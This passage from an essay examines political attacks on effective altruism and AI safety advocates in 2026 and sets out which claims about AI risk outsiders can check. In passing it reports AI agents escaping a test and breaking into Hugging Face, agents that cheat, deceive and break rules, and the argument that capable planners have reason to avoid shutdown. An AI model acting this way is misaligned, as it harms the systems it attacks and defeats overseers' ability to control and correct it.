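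Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, said on Fox News that a "pretty dystopian" ideology lay behind both effective altruism and the calls for AI safety. Scribner also reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, described groups linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations could handicap the United States. Nolan and Forlini quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing the movement of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Gold (2026) reports in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the posts were part of an organised effort.

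A week later a memo was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, say that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it for him to read. According to the memo, effective altruists "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put foreigners before citizens, "shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people before the living. The adviser named Dario Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network, and called his family's connections "the Anthropic knot".

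Some of this is a hostile description of real beliefs. Effective altruists do think that a foreigner's well-being counts as much as a fellow citizen's, and some give money to help shrimp. The remark about future people fits strong longtermists but not the average member, who was neutral about longtermism in the movement's latest survey. Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge early on, though Nolan and Forlini name Ord and MacAskill as the movement's founders.

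Voters may reasonably dislike a movement with these beliefs. But those beliefs have no bearing on whether companies can control their AI agents, and an AI catastrophe would kill citizens and families along with everyone else. The administration has one argument that doesn't depend on who its opponents are, which is that slowing down would let China take the lead. Someone could accept that argument and still think AI is dangerous, since a race between two countries might make accidents more likely.

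### Claims of a coordinated campaign

Other writers then tried to show that effective altruists had organised the alarm. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the *Stanford Review*, Wang (2026) describes "a premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The main evidence concerns "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July signed by about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies.

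Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy. His colleague Steven Adler donated to a political committee whose money comes largely from a group that Anthropic funds. Encode AI's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Wang also points out that two congressmen who had received donations from Anthropic introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

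These jobs, grants and donations show that people connected with effective altruism helped to organise the letter and that Anthropic gives money to politicians. They don't show that anyone planned a campaign before the break-in. Open letters need organisers, and people who have worried about AI for ten years will naturally act when an AI company reports that over 1,200 of its agents escaped from a test. Adler had also worked on safety at OpenAI, which explains his interest regardless of his donations. Proving premeditation would take something like a message from June that set out the plan.

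Chains of association can also connect almost anyone. Peter Thiel co-founded the *Stanford Review* in 1987 and later became the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute. One could therefore use the same method to link the newspaper itself to the network Wang set out to expose.

#### Coxon's resignation

Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon was not an ordinary programmer who became frightened by his work. In 2021, before he worked at any AI company, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics with technology, which has reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 he reportedly received a scholarship of $20,159 from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip", because the recipients' records no longer seem to be public.

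If the account is right, it weakens Coxon's testimony in one respect. An engineer with no earlier views who becomes alarmed inside a company has probably seen something alarming, whereas someone who joined already afraid might have resigned whatever he saw. But Goertzel's claim that a network helped Coxon time his resignation for publicity is an inference from Coxon's background and the amount of attention he got. Goertzel also accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, and reports that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that Coxon is sincere, though he could still be wrong.

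*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so his general view of the danger may come from the same source as Coxon's. His statement about the plan is much better evidence, because he is in a position to know whether his employer has one, and Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain from his admission just before it sold shares to the public.

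#### Attacks on the testers

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) applies the same approach to the testing group METR. The article objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the US government. Opinions about immigration don't affect whether an AI agent deleted a file. The article also mentions METR's closeness to Anthropic, which is a fairer concern because a company's favoured tester might be reluctant to embarrass it.

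Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reports critics' claim that Moskovitz's network fuels a coordinated campaign of AI "doomerism". Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, says that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. Moskovitz's money does reach a large part of the field, so it is a mistake to count the field's warnings as independent of one another. But shared funding doesn't prove that the funder tells people what to say.

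### How the movement answered

Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism didn't treat the attacks as entirely malicious. He told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that the movement could explain them better. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, said in the same eNCA report that having no leader is good for the movement, even if it means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". It is also harder to imagine a leaderless movement running a secret campaign, though the movement's largest funder has considerable power without holding any office in it.

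Peter Singer was more combative. In Jamil's newsletter post, which is written in Singer's voice, Singer says that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people wanted, and that recent hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have proved them right. This is a good kind of reply because anyone can compare the predictions with events. But the prediction was fairly modest, and its success doesn't confirm the larger prediction about human extinction. Singer also brings up Trump's low approval rating and the administration's cuts to foreign aid. Those may be reasons to vote against the president, but using them to defend a view about AI repeats the critics' mistake.

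Anthropic mostly responded by distancing itself from effective altruism. Amodei has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member of the movement, and Amanda Askell has said that it is "not a theme of the organization", as Curi and Caputo report.

### Motives on the other side

People who profit from faster AI have motives too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, Huang's company sells AI chips, and Goertzel has spent decades trying to build the technology that Coxon fears. Curi and Caputo quote an unnamed Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company and calls what effective altruists say about AI safety "bullshit". Nolan and Forlini write that the administration fears a slowdown could bring down the stock market.

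The industry also spends heavily on politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections. The donors include OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The total also includes money from Anthropic, which funds a group on the other side of the debate about regulation, so not all of it was given to oppose safety rules. The Campaign Legal Center campaigns for stricter limits on political spending, so it has a reason to make the problem look large.

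The rule from the Bayesian example also applies to these people. If an investor would call AI safe whether or not it was, his reassurance should not change the estimated odds that it is safe, in either direction. Similarly, a safety researcher's salary isn't evidence that AI is safe.

Warnings from the heads of AI companies are hard to weigh. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all called for slower development in September 2026, seemingly against their interests. But a company that is ahead might welcome a rule that stops others from catching up, and calling a product dangerously powerful can also advertise it. For a reader who doesn't know which motive is stronger, these warnings are only weak evidence of danger.

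People can also easily use arguments from motive to support opposing conclusions. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues from the left in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's rich embraced the movement because it justified their wealth. Williams thinks the movement is too close to the AI companies to stop them, while the White House memo presents it as an enemy of American technology. Each account has some basis in fact, since effective altruists have funded AI companies, worked for them and campaigned to restrain them. But these accounts of whom the movement serves can't establish how dangerous AI is.

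### What an outsider can check

| Claim about AI risk | What an outsider can check | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI agents sometimes cheat or attack real systems | Tests on public models, and the accounts of the companies involved | How often this happens inside AI companies |
| A capable planner with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown | Each step of the argument | Whether the systems that companies train resemble such a planner |
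| Safety work is worth its cost to people alive today | The arithmetic | The size of the risk, and how much the work reduces it |
| Safety methods will still work on far more capable systems | Very little, because nobody has such a system to test | Researchers' judgement |
| AI has a 5 or 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe | How well the same people have forecast other things | The number itself |

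The evidence about current systems depends least on the movement. OpenAI, which was embarrassed by the break-in, and Hugging Face, which was its victim, both described it. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, was one of only two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate, according to Stan. Someone who distrusts Redwood still has OpenAI's own admission. AISI also reported a failure in a test that it had set up itself. Anyone with some programming skill and a modest budget can give a public model a task that is easier to complete by cheating, and count how often it cheats.

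Origins matter most for estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy when he made his estimate, and Ord helped to found effective altruism, so their estimates are not independent of each other. The 2022 survey of machine learning researchers is more independent, because most respondents had no known connection with the movement. But AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received money from the movement's funders, and only about 17 per cent of the researchers it contacted replied. Those who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond.

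A person who trusts nobody in the network can still establish that current training produces agents that sometimes deceive people and break rules. They can also follow the argument that this would be much more dangerous in a far more capable system, and see that nobody has demonstrated a reliable way to prevent it. But they can't get a figure for how likely the worst outcome is without trusting someone's judgement, and that applies equally to the sceptics' figure of nearly zero.
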